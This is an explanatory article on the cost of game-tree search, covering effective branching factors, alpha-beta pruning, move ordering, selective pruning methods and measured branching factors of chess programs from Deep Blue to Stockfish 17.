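# Pruning, Learned Evaluation and the Exponential Cost of Search

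## What is an effective branching factor?

In artificial intelligence, search means choosing a course of action by working through possible sequences of choices and comparing where they lead. A chess program considers a move, the replies to it, the answers to those replies, and so on. A program for a sliding-tile puzzle tries sequences of slides until one reaches the goal. The number of sequences multiplies with each step, so the computation needed to look d steps ahead grows roughly as B^d, where B, the effective branching factor, is the number of choices per step that the program actually has to examine. Many of the ideas that made computers strong at games reduce this computation. Some lower B, while others only take a fixed number of steps off d, and the two have very different effects on how far a program can look ahead.

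### Game trees and minimax

A game tree shows everything that can happen from a given position, which is the root of the tree. Each legal move leads to a new position one level down, and each of those has moves of its own. A position with nothing below it is a leaf. A ply is one move by one player, so White's move and Black's reply make two plies. Arthur Samuel introduced the term in a paper on machine learning, according to *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986). If two orders of moves lead to the same board, the tree contains that board twice.

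Minimax is the rule for working out what the root is worth. It starts from numbers at the leaves, where a high number is good for the first player and a low one is good for the opponent. The first player tries to maximise the final value and the opponent tries to minimise it. Marsland uses a tree three plies deep with two moves at every position, which gives eight leaves:

| First player's move | Opponent's reply | Values of the two leaves | What the first player then takes |
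|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 5, 4 | 5 |
| A | A2 | 6, 1 | 6 |
| B | B1 | 9, 7 | 9 |
| B | B2 | 3, 2 | 3 |

The calculation runs from the bottom of the tree up. The first player makes the last move, and so takes the larger number of each pair. One ply higher, the opponent takes the smaller result, which is 5 after move A (by replying A1) and 3 after move B (by replying B2). The first player should therefore play A, and the root is worth 5. Move B leads to the 9, the highest leaf in the tree, but a competent opponent will avoid it by replying B2.

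With a complete tree, this procedure plays perfectly. David Eppstein explains in his UC Irvine lecture notes, *Minimax and negamax search* (1997), that the trees for interesting games are too big for this. Programs instead stop at a chosen depth, treat the positions there as leaves, and replace the true results with guesses from an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without further search. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed such a function for chess and combined it with minimax. The simplest evaluation functions only count the pieces on each side. Better ones, as Marsland describes, also measure features such as pawn structure and king safety.

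Search depth matters because the evaluation is a guess, and a shallow search can report a large advantage that a deeper search does not find. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) ran Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, on all 960 starting positions of a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces. At a depth setting of 10, the program scored one position as 5.89 pawns better for White, more than the value of a rook. The highest score was about 1.16 pawns at depth 15 and 0.81 at depth 30.

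### From branching factor to cost

The branching factor, b, is the average number of legal moves at each position. If every position has exactly b moves, there are b positions after one ply, b² after two, and b^d after d plies. Adding up all the levels gives

1 + b + b² + … + b^d ≈ b^d × 1/(1 − 1/b).

For b = 35, the correction on the right is about 1.03, so the last level accounts for nearly all the computation. For b = 2, it is about 2, equivalent to one extra ply. In both cases, the total computation is b^d times a constant that makes little difference to what follows.

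Marsland puts b for chess at about 35, a rough average over very different positions. In *Statistical analysis of chess games* (2023), Barthelemy counted the legal moves in about 3,000 games played by Stockfish and found that the average rises from about 20 to about 40 over the first 20 moves, then falls back to 20 over the next 20. The exact figure hardly affects how far ahead a program can look. A search of a billion positions covers 6.4 plies if b is 25 and 5.6 plies if b is 40. Differences between games are larger. Eppstein notes that a player in checkers may often have as few as three moves to consider, while a player in Go has hundreds. A billion positions would cover almost 19 plies at three moves per position, and fewer than four at 250.

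A plain average of the number of moves can underestimate the branching factor when some positions have more moves than others. *The Branching Factor of Regular Search Spaces* (Edelkamp and Korf, 1998) shows this with the Five Puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with five tiles on a board of two rows and three columns. There are two possible slides when the empty square is in one of the four corners, and three when it is in one of the two middle squares. The average over the six squares is 2.33. This is too low because positions with more moves produce more descendants, and the empty square is in the middle more often in the tree than an even average over the board assumes. Edelkamp and Korf instead count the descendants of each type of position. A corner position leads to one corner position and one middle position, while a middle position leads to two corner positions and one middle position.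 Deep in the tree, the share of middle positions settles at √2 − 1, or about 41%, and each level is 2.414 times the size of the one above. Over 50 moves, a branching factor of 2.414 gives a tree more than five times as large as 2.33 does.

The branching factor b is a property of the game, while the effective branching factor B is a property of a particular program playing it. The two differ because real programs skip much of the tree. Stockfish, for example, does not examine 35^30 positions, a 47-digit number, when it searches to depth 30. Eppstein defines B as the branching factor at which searching a plain, uniform tree would take as much computation as the program's actual search.

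Chess programmers usually measure B another way. Their programs search to depth 1, then 2, then 3, until time runs out, a method called iterative deepening. The early rounds waste little time because the last one takes far longer. The Chess Programming Wiki gives the conventional definition of B as the average ratio between the positions visited (or the time used) in one round and in the round before. If a search to depth d visits exactly B^d positions, this ratio and the backward calculation give the same value. They differ when a program saves a fixed number of plies.

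### Three ways to search deeper

Suppose a program can afford to examine N positions. The greatest depth it can reach is the largest d for which B^d is no more than N. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

solvable size = log(N) / log(B).

In a game, solvable size is a depth in plies. In other problems it may be the length of a solution or the number of items in a puzzle. The formula gives three ways to increase it.

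If a new machine is s times as fast, it can examine sN positions in the same time, and the solvable size becomes log(N)/log(B) + log(s)/log(B). The gain, log(s)/log(B), is the same whether the program was searching 6 plies or 60. A table from the University of Maryland shows how small this gain is. At a billion operations per second, a method that takes 2^n steps can handle a problem of size 30 in one second and size 55 in a year. The year is more than 30 million times as long, but it adds only 25 to the solvable size. With a method that takes n² steps, the same extra time multiplies the solvable size by more than 5,000.

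A depth offset takes a fixed number of plies, k, off the search, which reduces the work from b^d to b^(d−k). This would happen if, for example, a better evaluation function made a four-ply search as reliable as a six-ply search with the old one. The solvable size becomes log(N)/log(b) + k. Edelkamp's *Prediction of Regular Search Tree Growth by Spectral Analysis* describes the heuristic in puzzle-solving programs (an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal) as "a bonus to the search depth".

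A depth offset is equivalent to a faster machine. Searching k fewer plies divides the computing time by b^k, so at 35 moves per position, a machine must be 1,225 times as fast to match an offset of only two plies.

Lowering the effective branching factor from b to B multiplies the solvable size by log(b)/log(B), whatever the budget. If this doubles a program's search depth from 6 plies to 12, it would also double the depth from 60 to 120 on a larger budget. In *A Measure & Conquer Approach for the Analysis of Exact Algorithms*, Fomin, Grandoni and Kratsch give this advantage as one reason to study exponential algorithms, since a faster computer only adds to the solvable size. One of their examples is the minimum dominating set problem, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network such that every other point is next to a member of the set. Trying all the subsets of n points takes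 about 2^n steps. Fomin and colleagues prove that a cleverer algorithm needs at most about 2^(0.598n), ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. With a budget of a billion steps, that raises the solvable size from about 30 points to about 50.

The Five Puzzle provides an even simpler example. A program that never undoes its last slide can still find a shortest solution, since no shortest solution contains a slide followed immediately by its reversal. Edelkamp and Korf calculate that this rule lowers the branching factor from 2.414 to 1.353. With the same amount of computation, the program can then search sequences almost three times as long.

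A claim that a technique has lowered the effective branching factor needs measurements at several depths, because a depth offset can look like a lower base in a single search. Suppose a program has b = 35 and an offset of two plies. A search to depth 6 then examines 35^4 positions, and the sixth root of that number gives B = 10.7. The same calculation gives 19.4 at depth 12 and 31.1 at depth 60, approaching 35. The ratio between successive rounds is 35 throughout, which correctly measures how fast the search grows.

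A reduction is an offset only if k stays fixed as the search gets deeper. If k grows in proportion to d, the reduction amounts to a lower base. With k equal to half of d, for instance, the work is b^(d/2), which equals (√b)^d, so halving the exponent is the same as replacing the branching factor with its square root. As Sturtevant (2013) points out in *Minimax, Alpha-Beta pruning*, alpha-beta pruning, the standard way of skipping moves that cannot affect the result, achieves this with perfect move ordering and so doubles the search depth.

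### A billion chess positions

The table below shows the size of these effects in chess, for a budget of a billion positions and for a machine a thousand times as fast. It uses three values of the base: 35, for a search that skips nothing; 5.92, the square root of 35; and 2, a round number chosen to show what a much more selective program would gain.

| Effective branching factor | Plies with a billion positions | Plies with a trillion positions | Gain from the faster machine |
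|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 1.9 |
| 5.92 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 39.9 | 10.0 |

At base 35, a search of a billion positions reaches just under six plies (three moves by each player), and a machine a thousand times as fast adds less than two more. Lowering the base to 5.92 adds almost six plies on the original machine. Getting the same gain from hardware alone would take a machine a billion times as fast, because doubling the depth at a fixed base squares the number of positions. Matching the 29.9 plies of the last row at base 35 would take a machine about 10^37 times as fast.

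As the right-hand column shows, a lower base also increases the number of plies gained from each later improvement in hardware, so reducing the base and improving the hardware reinforce each other. A fixed offset adds its k plies once and does not change how many plies later hardware adds.

The computation required still grows exponentially with depth for any fixed base above 1. At a base of 5.92, each extra ply multiplies it by almost six, and each extra pair of plies by 35. Even at a base of 2, ten more plies multiply it by about a thousand.

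This arithmetic also bears on the future of AI. Some writers argue that exponential growth in the computation required leaves little room for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Edward Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, argued against an intelligence explosion by pointing out that chess ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. The argument's strength depends on whether greater intelligence acts like more computing power, which adds a few plies to a search, or like a lower effective branching factor, which multiplies its depth.

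## How does alpha-beta pruning halve the exponent?

Alpha-beta pruning computes the same minimax value as a full search while examining far fewer positions. It works because one good reply is enough to reject a move. In an example from the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha-Beta* page, White has studied one move thoroughly and found that it leads to an even position. White then considers a second move and sees that the first reply examined wins a rook for Black. Black may have an even better reply that wins the queen, but White doesn't need to look for it because the second move is already worse than the first. The reply that wins the rook is called a refutation of White's second move.

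Several people seem to have found the method independently in the 1950s. Plaat's doctoral thesis on game-tree search, *Research & Re-Search* (1996), traces the name to John McCarthy. Samuel later said his checkers programs of the late 1950s already used the idea, but that he had considered other parts of them more important.

### Two bounds and a refuted move

The algorithm keeps two numbers as it searches the tree. Alpha is the minimum value the first player can already guarantee, and beta is the maximum value the opponent can already hold the first player to. They start at minus infinity and plus infinity and move closer together as the search goes on. A position can affect the result only if its value lies between them. Once the program can tell that the value lies outside this range, it skips the position's remaining moves, which is called a cutoff.

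Marsland's eight-leaf tree from the previous section is large enough to show this. The first player chooses A or B, the opponent replies, and the first player moves again. The program takes the moves in the order in which they appeared there:

1. After A and A1, the leaves are 5 and 4, and the first player takes the 5. The opponent can therefore hold move A to 5, so beta is 5 for the rest of the work on A.
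2. After A and A2, the first leaf is 6. The first player would get at least 6 here, so the opponent will prefer A1. The program skips the other leaf, a 1. Move A is worth 5, and alpha becomes 5.
3. After B and B1, the leaves are 9 and 7, and the first player takes the 9. This does not yet rule out B.
4. After B and B2, the leaves are 3 and 2, and the first player takes the 3. Move B is worth only 3, so the first player keeps A.

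The program has examined seven of the eight leaves. It skipped only one because it examined the opponent's weaker reply to B first. If it starts with B2 instead, it finds that B is worth no more than 3. That is below alpha, so it skips B1 and both its leaves, and examines only five leaves in all. The answer is 5 in any order, but in the worst order (B before A, B1 before B2, A2 before A1, and the smaller leaf of each pair first) the program examines all eight leaves.

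The bounds also apply further down the tree. *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (Hsu, 2012) describes a case in which the first player already has a move worth 15. Three plies into the alternative, it is the opponent's turn, and the first option examined leads to a 7. The program can skip the opponent's other options. If play reached this position, the first player would get at most 7 and would have done better to take the 15. The position's exact value doesn't matter if play would never reach it. Knuth and Moore suspected that these deep cutoffs matter little on average (*An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, 1975), and Baudet proved this for trees with random leaf values (*On the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, 1977).

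### The smallest proof of a value

Any exact method must evaluate at least five leaves in Marsland's tree. To prove that the root is worth exactly 5, it must show both that the first player can get at least 5 and that the opponent can prevent anything more.

Each argument is a strategy, a choice of move for every situation a player might face. The first player's strategy is to play A, then take the 5 after A1 or the 6 after A2, which guarantees at least 5. The opponent's strategy is to answer A with A1 and B with B2. The first player can then reach only the leaves 5, 4, 3 and 2, and so gets at most 5. The first player's strategy covers two leaves and the opponent's covers four. They share the leaf worth 5, where the game ends if both players follow their strategies, so together they cover 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 leaves.

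Plaat uses the same reasoning to count the leaves in a tree of any size. Suppose that every position has b moves and the tree is d plies deep. A strategy for the first player contains one move at each of the first player's turns and all b moves at each of the opponent's. The opponent moves d/2 times, rounded down, so this strategy has b^⌊d/2⌋ leaves. The opponent's strategy has b^⌈d/2⌉ leaves, with d/2 rounded up. Played against each other, the two strategies produce a single line of play, so they have exactly one leaf in common. Together they contain

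b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves. This is the minimal tree of Knuth and Moore, the best case for alpha-beta.

The count is a lower limit for every exact algorithm, not only alpha-beta. Suppose a program reports that the root is worth v without having checked all the leaves of even one strategy that guarantees the first player v. Then each of the first player's strategies contains a leaf known to be below v or a leaf the program has not seen. If all the unseen leaves are below v, the root is worth less than v and the program is wrong. The same argument applies to the opponent, so a program that is right on every tree must examine at least one full strategy for each player. Hsu sets out the stronger theorem that, for any tree and any exact algorithm, some ordering of the moves makes alpha-beta examine only leaves that the other algorithm also examines.

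A smaller proof is enough when the value is the best or worst the game allows. If the first player has a forced win, for instance, no result can be better, so that player's winning strategy is a complete proof. In a tree of even depth, this halves the number of leaves, but the exponent is still d/2.

In chess, with b = 35 and d = 6, the minimal tree has 35³ + 35³ − 1 = 85,749 leaves. The full tree has 1.84 billion, over 21,000 times as many. The table gives the figures for other depths.

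| Depth in plies | Leaves in the full tree | Leaves in the minimal tree | Growth of the minimal tree from the previous depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 | × 1.9 |
| 5 | 52,521,875 | 44,099 | × 18.0 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 | × 1.9 |
| 7 | 64,339,296,875 | 1,543,499 | × 18.0 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 | × 1.9 |

The growth is uneven because the number of moves the program must search varies between positions. *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* explains that an exact value for a position requires an exact value for one of its moves and a bound for each of the others, while a bound on a position requires only one of its moves. Along most lines, positions where every move must be searched alternate with positions where only one must be. Two more plies always multiply the work by about 35, which averages out at √35, or 5.92, per ply. A single extra ply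 can multiply it by 18 or by 1.9, so any measurement of the effective branching factor has to span an even number of plies.

With perfect ordering, alpha-beta therefore lowers the base from b to √b and doubles the depth the search can reach. Plaat considers a machine that evaluates a million positions per second and must play 40 moves in two hours, which allows 180 million positions per move. With 35 moves per position, a full search can complete 5 plies in that time. The minimal tree for 10 plies has about 105 million leaves, so the same machine could complete 10 plies with perfectly ordered alpha-beta.

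### What a wrong guess costs

To search only the minimal tree, a program must try a refutation first wherever one exists. The extra searching it does otherwise is easiest to calculate in a game that can only be won or lost. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The program must examine all b moves in a lost position, but it can stop at the first winning move in a won position.

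Let w be the average number of wasted moves, those that the program tries in a won position before it finds a winning one. Let W(d) and L(d) be the average number of leaves that it examines below a won position and a lost position with d plies to go. Then

L(d) = b × W(d−1)

W(d) = L(d−1) + w × W(d−1).

The second equation holds because the winning move leads to a position that the opponent has lost, while each wasted move leads to one that the opponent has won. If w is the same at every level, both quantities end up growing by a constant factor B per ply, where

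B² = wB + b, so B = (w + √(w² + 4b)) / 2.

*AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2025) derives this formula for one family of random games. If the program wastes no moves, B is √b. If each won position has a single winning move and the program always tries it last, w is b − 1 and B is b, so pruning gains nothing. The table shows the cases in between for b = 35.

| Order in which the program tries moves | Wasted moves (w) | Base (B) | Plies with a billion positions |
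|---|---|---|---|
| A winning move always first | 0 | 5.9 | 11.7 |
| One wasted move on average | 1 | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| Five wasted moves on average | 5 | 8.9 | 9.5 |
| No knowledge, independent random leaves | 10.1 | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Random order, worst-case tree | 17 | 18.9 | 7.1 |
| The only winning move always last | 34 | 35 | 5.8 |

Small errors in move ordering reduce search depth only slightly. With one wasted move in every won position, the search loses about half a ply on this budget. With no information about which moves are best, it loses much more, although how much depends on the tree.

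The worst-case tree has just one winning move in each won position. If the program tries moves in a fixed order, an adversary who knows the order can put that move last everywhere and force a full search. A random order prevents this. On average, the program then tries half of the other 34 moves first, so w is 17. Setting w to (b − 1)/2 in the formula gives

B = (b − 1 + √(b² + 14b + 1)) / 4,

which is the base that Saks and Wigderson (1986), in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees*, obtained for randomised search. They left out some of the proofs for trees with more than two branches, and Kurita, Shimizu and Suzuki (2022), in *Weakly balanced multi-branching AND-OR trees*, reconstructed them.

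Randomness alone cannot bring the base down to the square root. *Randomized vs. deterministic decision tree complexity for read-once Boolean functions* (1991) proves that any randomised form of alpha-beta must evaluate at least n^0.51 positions in a game tree with n final positions. At 35 moves per position, the base is therefore at least 6.1, compared with 5.9 for perfect ordering. This difference, though small, shows that a program cannot reach the best case on every tree without some knowledge of which moves are good.

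### Random leaves

The figure of 12.8 comes from a model that dominated the early analysis of alpha-beta, in which every leaf gets its value at random, independently of all the others. In a win-or-lose game, let x be the probability that the player to move has a won position. The position is lost only if all b moves lead to positions that the opponent wins, which happens with probability x^b. The probability therefore stays the same from one level to the next if 1 − x = x^b, that is, if x solves

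x^b + x = 1.

For b = 35, x is 0.928. The program always tries the first move. It tries the second only if the first turned out to be a win for the opponent, which has probability x, and the third only if the first two did, which has probability x². The average number of moves that it tries is

1 + x + x² + … + x^(b−1) = (1 − x^b)/(1 − x) = x/(1 − x),

where the last step uses 1 − x^b = x. This comes to 12.8. Because the leaves are independent, the outcomes of earlier moves carry no information about the cost of the next one, so the number of leaves examined is 12.8^d on average.

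Real evaluation functions return many different values, and alpha-beta took longer to analyze on such trees. According to Pearl's *The Solution for the Branching Factor of the Alpha-Beta Pruning Algorithm*, simulations in 1973 suggested a base of about b^0.72, and Baudet later narrowed the range of possible bases. Pearl then proved that the base is exactly x/(1 − x) when the leaf values come from a continuous range. The shape of the distribution has no effect, since alpha-beta uses only the order of the values. He also proved that no algorithm that examines the leaves in a fixed direction has a lower base on these trees. For up to about a thousand moves per position, Pearl found that 0.925 × b^0.747 fits the exact answer well, and concluded that alpha-beta searches about 4/3 as deep as a full search (the exact multiple at b = 35 is 1.39).

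Boige and colleagues object that trees with independent leaves are so easy to search that good performance on them is weak evidence of an algorithm's quality. The probability that the player to move wins stays the same from level to level only if x = 0.928. Suppose that the player to move wins at 90% of the leaves instead. One level up, the probability of a win is 97.5%, and two levels up it is 59%. Three levels up, nearly every position is won, four levels up nearly every position is lost, and the levels alternate from there. The value of the root is therefore almost certain before the search begins, most moves in a won position win, and even an unskilled search attains a base of √b. Apart from rare special cases, the same thing happens whenever the leaves can take only a limited number of values.

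In chess, however, neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, because a winning position for White usually has many wins for White below it. Boige and colleagues propose a "forward model" that builds in some of this dependence by generating the tree from the top down. It starts with a value for the root. A randomly chosen move passes that value to the next position. The other moves get random values from a fixed distribution, excluding any that would make the original position better than its assigned value. This repeats at every position down to the leaves.

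In the win-or-lose version, the difficulty depends on q, the probability that any other move in a won position also wins. The base is √b when every move wins (q = 1) and that of Saks and Wigderson when only one does (q = 0). With 35 moves per position, their formula for wasted moves gives a base of 6.4 at q = 1/2 and 14.7 at q = 1/35, compared with 12.8 in the hardest case with independent leaves. The gap between 14.7 and 12.8 widens in games with more moves per position, because the base at q = 1/b grows in proportion to b, while the base for independent leaves, x/(1 − x), grows only as b/log b.

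For games with many possible values, Boige and colleagues compare alpha-beta with Test, a simpler procedure that only determines whether the root's value is at least a given threshold. If the values run from −n to n, running Test on all 2n thresholds finds the exact value. They prove that alpha-beta requires, on average, at most as much computation as all these tests together and at least as much as the most demanding one. These bounds differ by a factor of at most 2n, which does not depend on depth, so the computation for alpha-beta and Test grows exponentially with depth at the same base.

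They also study Scout, an algorithm that first tests whether a move can beat the best one so far and works out its exact value only if it can. Its base is no higher than Test's, and in their calculations the two were equal. The algorithms differed in the constant factor. With 10 moves per position and values from −5 to 5, Scout needed the least computation. Alpha-beta needed the most at every level of difficulty, and in very deep trees it needed as much as running all ten tests.

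A constant factor in the work changes the depth a search can reach by a fixed number of plies. Alpha-beta takes at most ten times as much work here as the most demanding single test, and with 10 moves per position a factor of ten changes the reachable depth by at most two plies, however deep the search. This difference is still a practical reason to prefer Scout, and modern chess programs use improved versions of it. But the choice between these algorithms doesn't affect the base of the exponential, which depends on the tree and the order of the moves.

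The forward model is also limited, as its inventors acknowledge, because it assumes that every position has the same number of moves, every line has the same length, and the same distribution applies throughout. The model puts the best move in a random place, so its results describe a program with no information about which move to try first. Real games often provide some. When neighbouring positions have related values, a quick look at a move gives some indication of how it will turn out, and a program can use that to order the moves.

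### How close real programs come

Plaat describes the main ways that game programs guess the best move. A chess program may try captures first, since these are often refutations. Jonathan Schaeffer's history heuristic keeps a score for every move and raises it whenever that move causes a cutoff or proves best anywhere in the tree, so that the program can try high-scoring moves first. A program that uses iterative deepening stores the best move it found at each position in a large table, and tries that move first when it searches again one ply deeper.

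Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured how well this works in three tournament programs: Phoenix for chess, Keyano for Othello and Chinook for checkers. The three games average about 35, 10 and 3 moves per position. They searched 20 test positions per game, to 9 plies in chess and Othello and 17 in checkers. Among the positions where a cutoff occurred, they recorded how often the first move tried caused it. The rate was over 90 to 95% for positions with a deep search below them. Near the leaves, where the table from the previous round is no help, it fell to about 90% in chess and checkers and 75% in Othello.

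At rates like these, a program comes close to the best case. If a chess program's first choice fails 10% of the time and each failure wastes five moves, then w is 0.5 and the base is about 6.2, compared with 5.9 for perfect ordering.

To compare the programs with the true minimum, Plaat and colleagues had to allow for transpositions, which are different orders of moves that lead to the same position. A program that recognises a transposition can reuse its earlier result, so the true minimum is smaller than a minimal tree that counts the position twice. To measure it, they first ran a normal search and saved the best move at each position. Searching again with these moves first gave the minimal tree, and a third search that also reused results for transpositions gave the "minimal graph". The minimal graph was a quarter of the size of the minimal tree in chess at 9 plies, and a ninth in checkers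 at 15 plies. The reduction was smaller in Othello, because a single move can change many squares, so different orders of moves seldom lead to the same position.

The saving from transpositions also lowers the base, but only modestly. A factor of 4 over 9 plies is about 14% per ply, consistent with the researchers' estimate that transpositions narrow the tree by 10 to 20% in chess and checkers. This saving is in addition to the reduction to the square root of b, because the formula for the minimal tree counts every position as new.

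All three programs came within a small factor of the minimal graph. Plaat and colleagues also collect figures reported by others for chess programs: Belle examined at most 2.2 times the minimum, Hitech 1.5 times, Phoenix 1.4 times and Zugzwang 1.2 times. Some such figures make a program's move ordering look better than it is, because the result depends on whether the search depth is odd or even. Going from an even depth to an odd one mostly adds positions below those where the program must examine every move anyway, so ordering hardly matters there. Going from an odd depth to an even one mostly adds positions below those where one good move is enough, so poor ordering adds more unnecessary work. The three programs did noticeably worse at even depths, and Plaat and colleagues recommend reporting those results. Hitech's 1.5 is more impressive because it came from searches of 8 plies, an even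 depth.

The title of their paper ends in a question mark because even the minimal graph is not the smallest possible. It contains the first refutation the program found at each position, and another might take less search to verify. In chess, a series of checks leaves the opponent few legal replies, so the tree below it is narrow. When the researchers looked for the refutation with the smallest subtree at every position, ignoring transpositions, the tree shrank by a factor of 1.16 in chess at 5 plies and 1.5 in Othello at 7 plies. In checkers, where captures are compulsory and the number of moves varies widely, it shrank by a factor of 4 to 5 at 9 and 10 plies. Finding these refutations required searching almost the whole tree, so a program cannot simply use them to search faster. The work did produce one practical technique, in which the program checks, before searching a position, whether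 any move leads to a position already in the table with a value good enough for a cutoff. This reduced the number of leaves by 22% in chess at 9 plies, equivalent to about a seventh of a ply.

By the 1990s, chess programs had gained most of what move ordering can provide. With perfect ordering, Hitech would have examined a third fewer positions and gained about a quarter of a ply. Ordering had brought the base most of the way down from 35 to about 6, the square root of 35, which is the lowest that exact search can reach on a uniform tree. To search much deeper with the same amount of computation, a program has to skip moves that might still matter, as selective search does.

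## How do chess programs go below the square root?

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a review of the field, Regan says that getting below a base of about 6 requires a compromise on soundness. A selective search makes that compromise by skipping moves that merely look bad or searching them less deeply. In 1986 Marsland advised programmers to avoid most of these methods because they sometimes discarded the key move, but leading chess programs now depend on them.

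### Null-move pruning

Null-move pruning relies on the fact that having the turn is nearly always an advantage in chess. Suppose it is White's turn, and the program only needs to determine whether White can reach beta, the value at which Black would avoid the position. Before trying any real move, the program lets White pass and searches Black's replies, usually two or three plies less deeply than normal. If White still reaches beta after Black has had two moves in a row, the program assumes that some real move would do at least as well and skips searching White's real moves.

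The equations from the previous section show how much this could save. With perfect move ordering, a won position takes as much work to search as the lost position that follows it, so W(d) = L(d−1). If passing always works and the search after it is two plies shallower, this becomes W(d) = L(d−3). A lost position still requires a search of every move, so L(d) = b × W(d−1). Therefore W(d) = b × W(d−4), and the base is the fourth root of b, or 2.4 for b = 35. Real programs save less, because passing often fails and the failed attempts take time. But the program can use the shortcut repeatedly along the same line, so the number of plies saved grows with depth, which reduces the base.

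The assumption fails in zugzwang, the chess term for a position where every available move makes things worse. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has only a king on e8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is king to f7. White then plays the king to d7, promotes the pawn and wins. If Black could pass, the game would be a draw, because White would have to abandon the pawn or stalemate Black by moving the king to e6. A program that tries the null move here scores this lost position as safe for Black. As Regan points out, zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames, where programs can detect the risk in advance.

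### Late-move reductions

In a well-ordered search the best move usually comes first, so moves near the end of the list are probably bad. A program with late-move reductions searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest several plies less deeply. If one of the later moves scores better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth. The Stockfish developers prefer reducing doubtful moves to pruning them outright, because a shallow search can still find a winning tactic.

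Searching some moves less deeply saves work in positions where every move fails, because the program has to check them all. Suppose it searches three of 35 moves to full depth and the other 32 three plies less deeply. If L(d) is the number of positions searched to depth d from such a position, and W(d) is the number from a position where some move succeeds, then L(d) = 3W(d−1) + 32W(d−4). With perfect ordering, the growth per ply, B, satisfies B² = 3 + 32/B³, which gives 2.3. Adding the idealised null move changes the left side to B⁴ and lowers B to 1.7.

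This method fails when the winning move is quiet and the program ranks it low. Regan notes that if late moves get half the normal depth, the search may not find a checkmate n plies away until round 2n. Stockfish's developers acknowledge that it misses some short checkmates that a plain full search would find at a lower depth.

### Futility pruning

Futility pruning applies near the horizon, the depth at which the search stops and the program evaluates the position. If the player to move is a rook short of the value needed and has only one ply left, the program skips quiet moves because they are very unlikely to make up the difference. It assumes that no quiet move can change the evaluation by more than a set margin. A related method stops the search when the evaluation for the player to move is already well above beta. Marsland warns that this can go wrong in zugzwang or when the player has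 two pieces under attack and can save only one.

Regan describes a position in which a quiet move saves a draw. White can force exchanges and come out a bishop and a knight ahead, normally a winning advantage worth six or seven pawns. Black then moves the king forward, attacking both pieces at once, and draws by capturing one of them. A program that applied futility pruning three plies from the horizon would skip the king move because Black is so far behind.

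Futility pruning works only within a fixed distance of the horizon, so it reduces the work by a roughly constant factor however deep the search goes. It is therefore a depth offset and does not change the base of the exponential.

### Why the lower bound still holds

The lower bound in the previous section applies only to programs that are right on every tree. A selective program can be wrong on some trees because it computes the value of a smaller, irregular tree.

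For this reason, the depth a modern program reports (its nominal depth) overstates how much it has examined. Nominal depth is the number of the current round of iterative deepening. Most lines end well before that depth, while extensions carry others, such as series of checks, beyond it. In a test from the starting position recorded in Stockfish's *Useful data*, Stockfish 17 finished round 50 after visiting 423 million positions. With 35 moves per position, a perfectly ordered exact search of that size would reach only about 11 plies. Reusing results for transpositions might add about one more ply, so the search cannot have been exact anywhere near depth 50.

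### Measured branching factors

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not use null-move pruning. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) write in *Deep Blue* that its designers wanted insurance against simple errors and had found early research on the method unconvincing. The machine searched an average of 126 million positions per second, or about 22.7 billion in three minutes. A three-minute search covered every move to an average depth of 12.2 plies, and the 12.2th root of 22.7 billion gives a base of about 7.1.

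That is above the square root of 35 because Deep Blue used much of its search to follow forcing lines, some for up to 40 plies. Campbell and colleagues found that these extensions typically reduced full-width depth by two plies. Adding those two plies back would lower the base to about 5.4. They later wrote that pruning might have improved the search significantly.

In June 2013, in the computer-chess forum discussion *Branching Factor of top engines*, Laskos began measuring how much different programs' searches grew per round on the same 30 middlegame positions. The table combines the results with figures for Deep Blue and two later versions of Stockfish. The Stockfish figures were calculated from the project's published counts.

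| Program | Year | Base | How measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 7.1 | Root of total positions, match average |
| Crafty 8.11 | about 1995 | 4.1 | Growth per round, 12 positions, depths 9–13 |
| AnMon 5.10 | about 2000 | 3.0 | Growth per round, 30 positions, depths 8–11 |
| Shredder 6 | 2002 | 2.5 | Growth per round, 30 positions, depths 8–14 |
| Komodo 8 | 2014 | 1.75 | Growth per round, 30 positions, depths 15–21 |
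| Stockfish, development version | 2014 | 1.56 | Growth per round, 30 positions, depths 17–23 |
| Stockfish 10 | 2018 | 1.42 | Growth per round, starting position, depths 20–49 |
| Stockfish 17 | 2024 | 1.24 | Growth per round, starting position, depths 20–49 |

The last two figures are less reliable because each comes from a single search. The Stockfish project takes the root of the total count, which gives 1.49 for version 17 at depth 49. This is higher than 1.24 because it averages in the early rounds, where the count grows faster. In 2013 Laskos predicted that the best programs would reach a base of about 1.3 by 2028, and on this rough evidence Stockfish reached it early.

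The newer versions also meet the first section's test for a lower base, because their advantage grows with depth, whereas an offset would have kept it at a constant ratio. Stockfish 10 visited 6.6 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30, and 338 times as many to reach depth 49.

A lower base helps only if each nominal ply still improves play, because a program could also reach a greater depth by throwing away good moves. To check this, Laskos had Komodo 8 play AnMon, a program about 15 years older, with both limited to the same nominal depth. Over 100 games at each depth, they were about equally strong from depth 3 to depth 9, even though at depth 8 Komodo visited an average of 17,000 positions and AnMon 830,000. When they had equal time, Komodo searched to an average depth of 16.8 against AnMon's 9.3 and scored 99.5 points out of 100.

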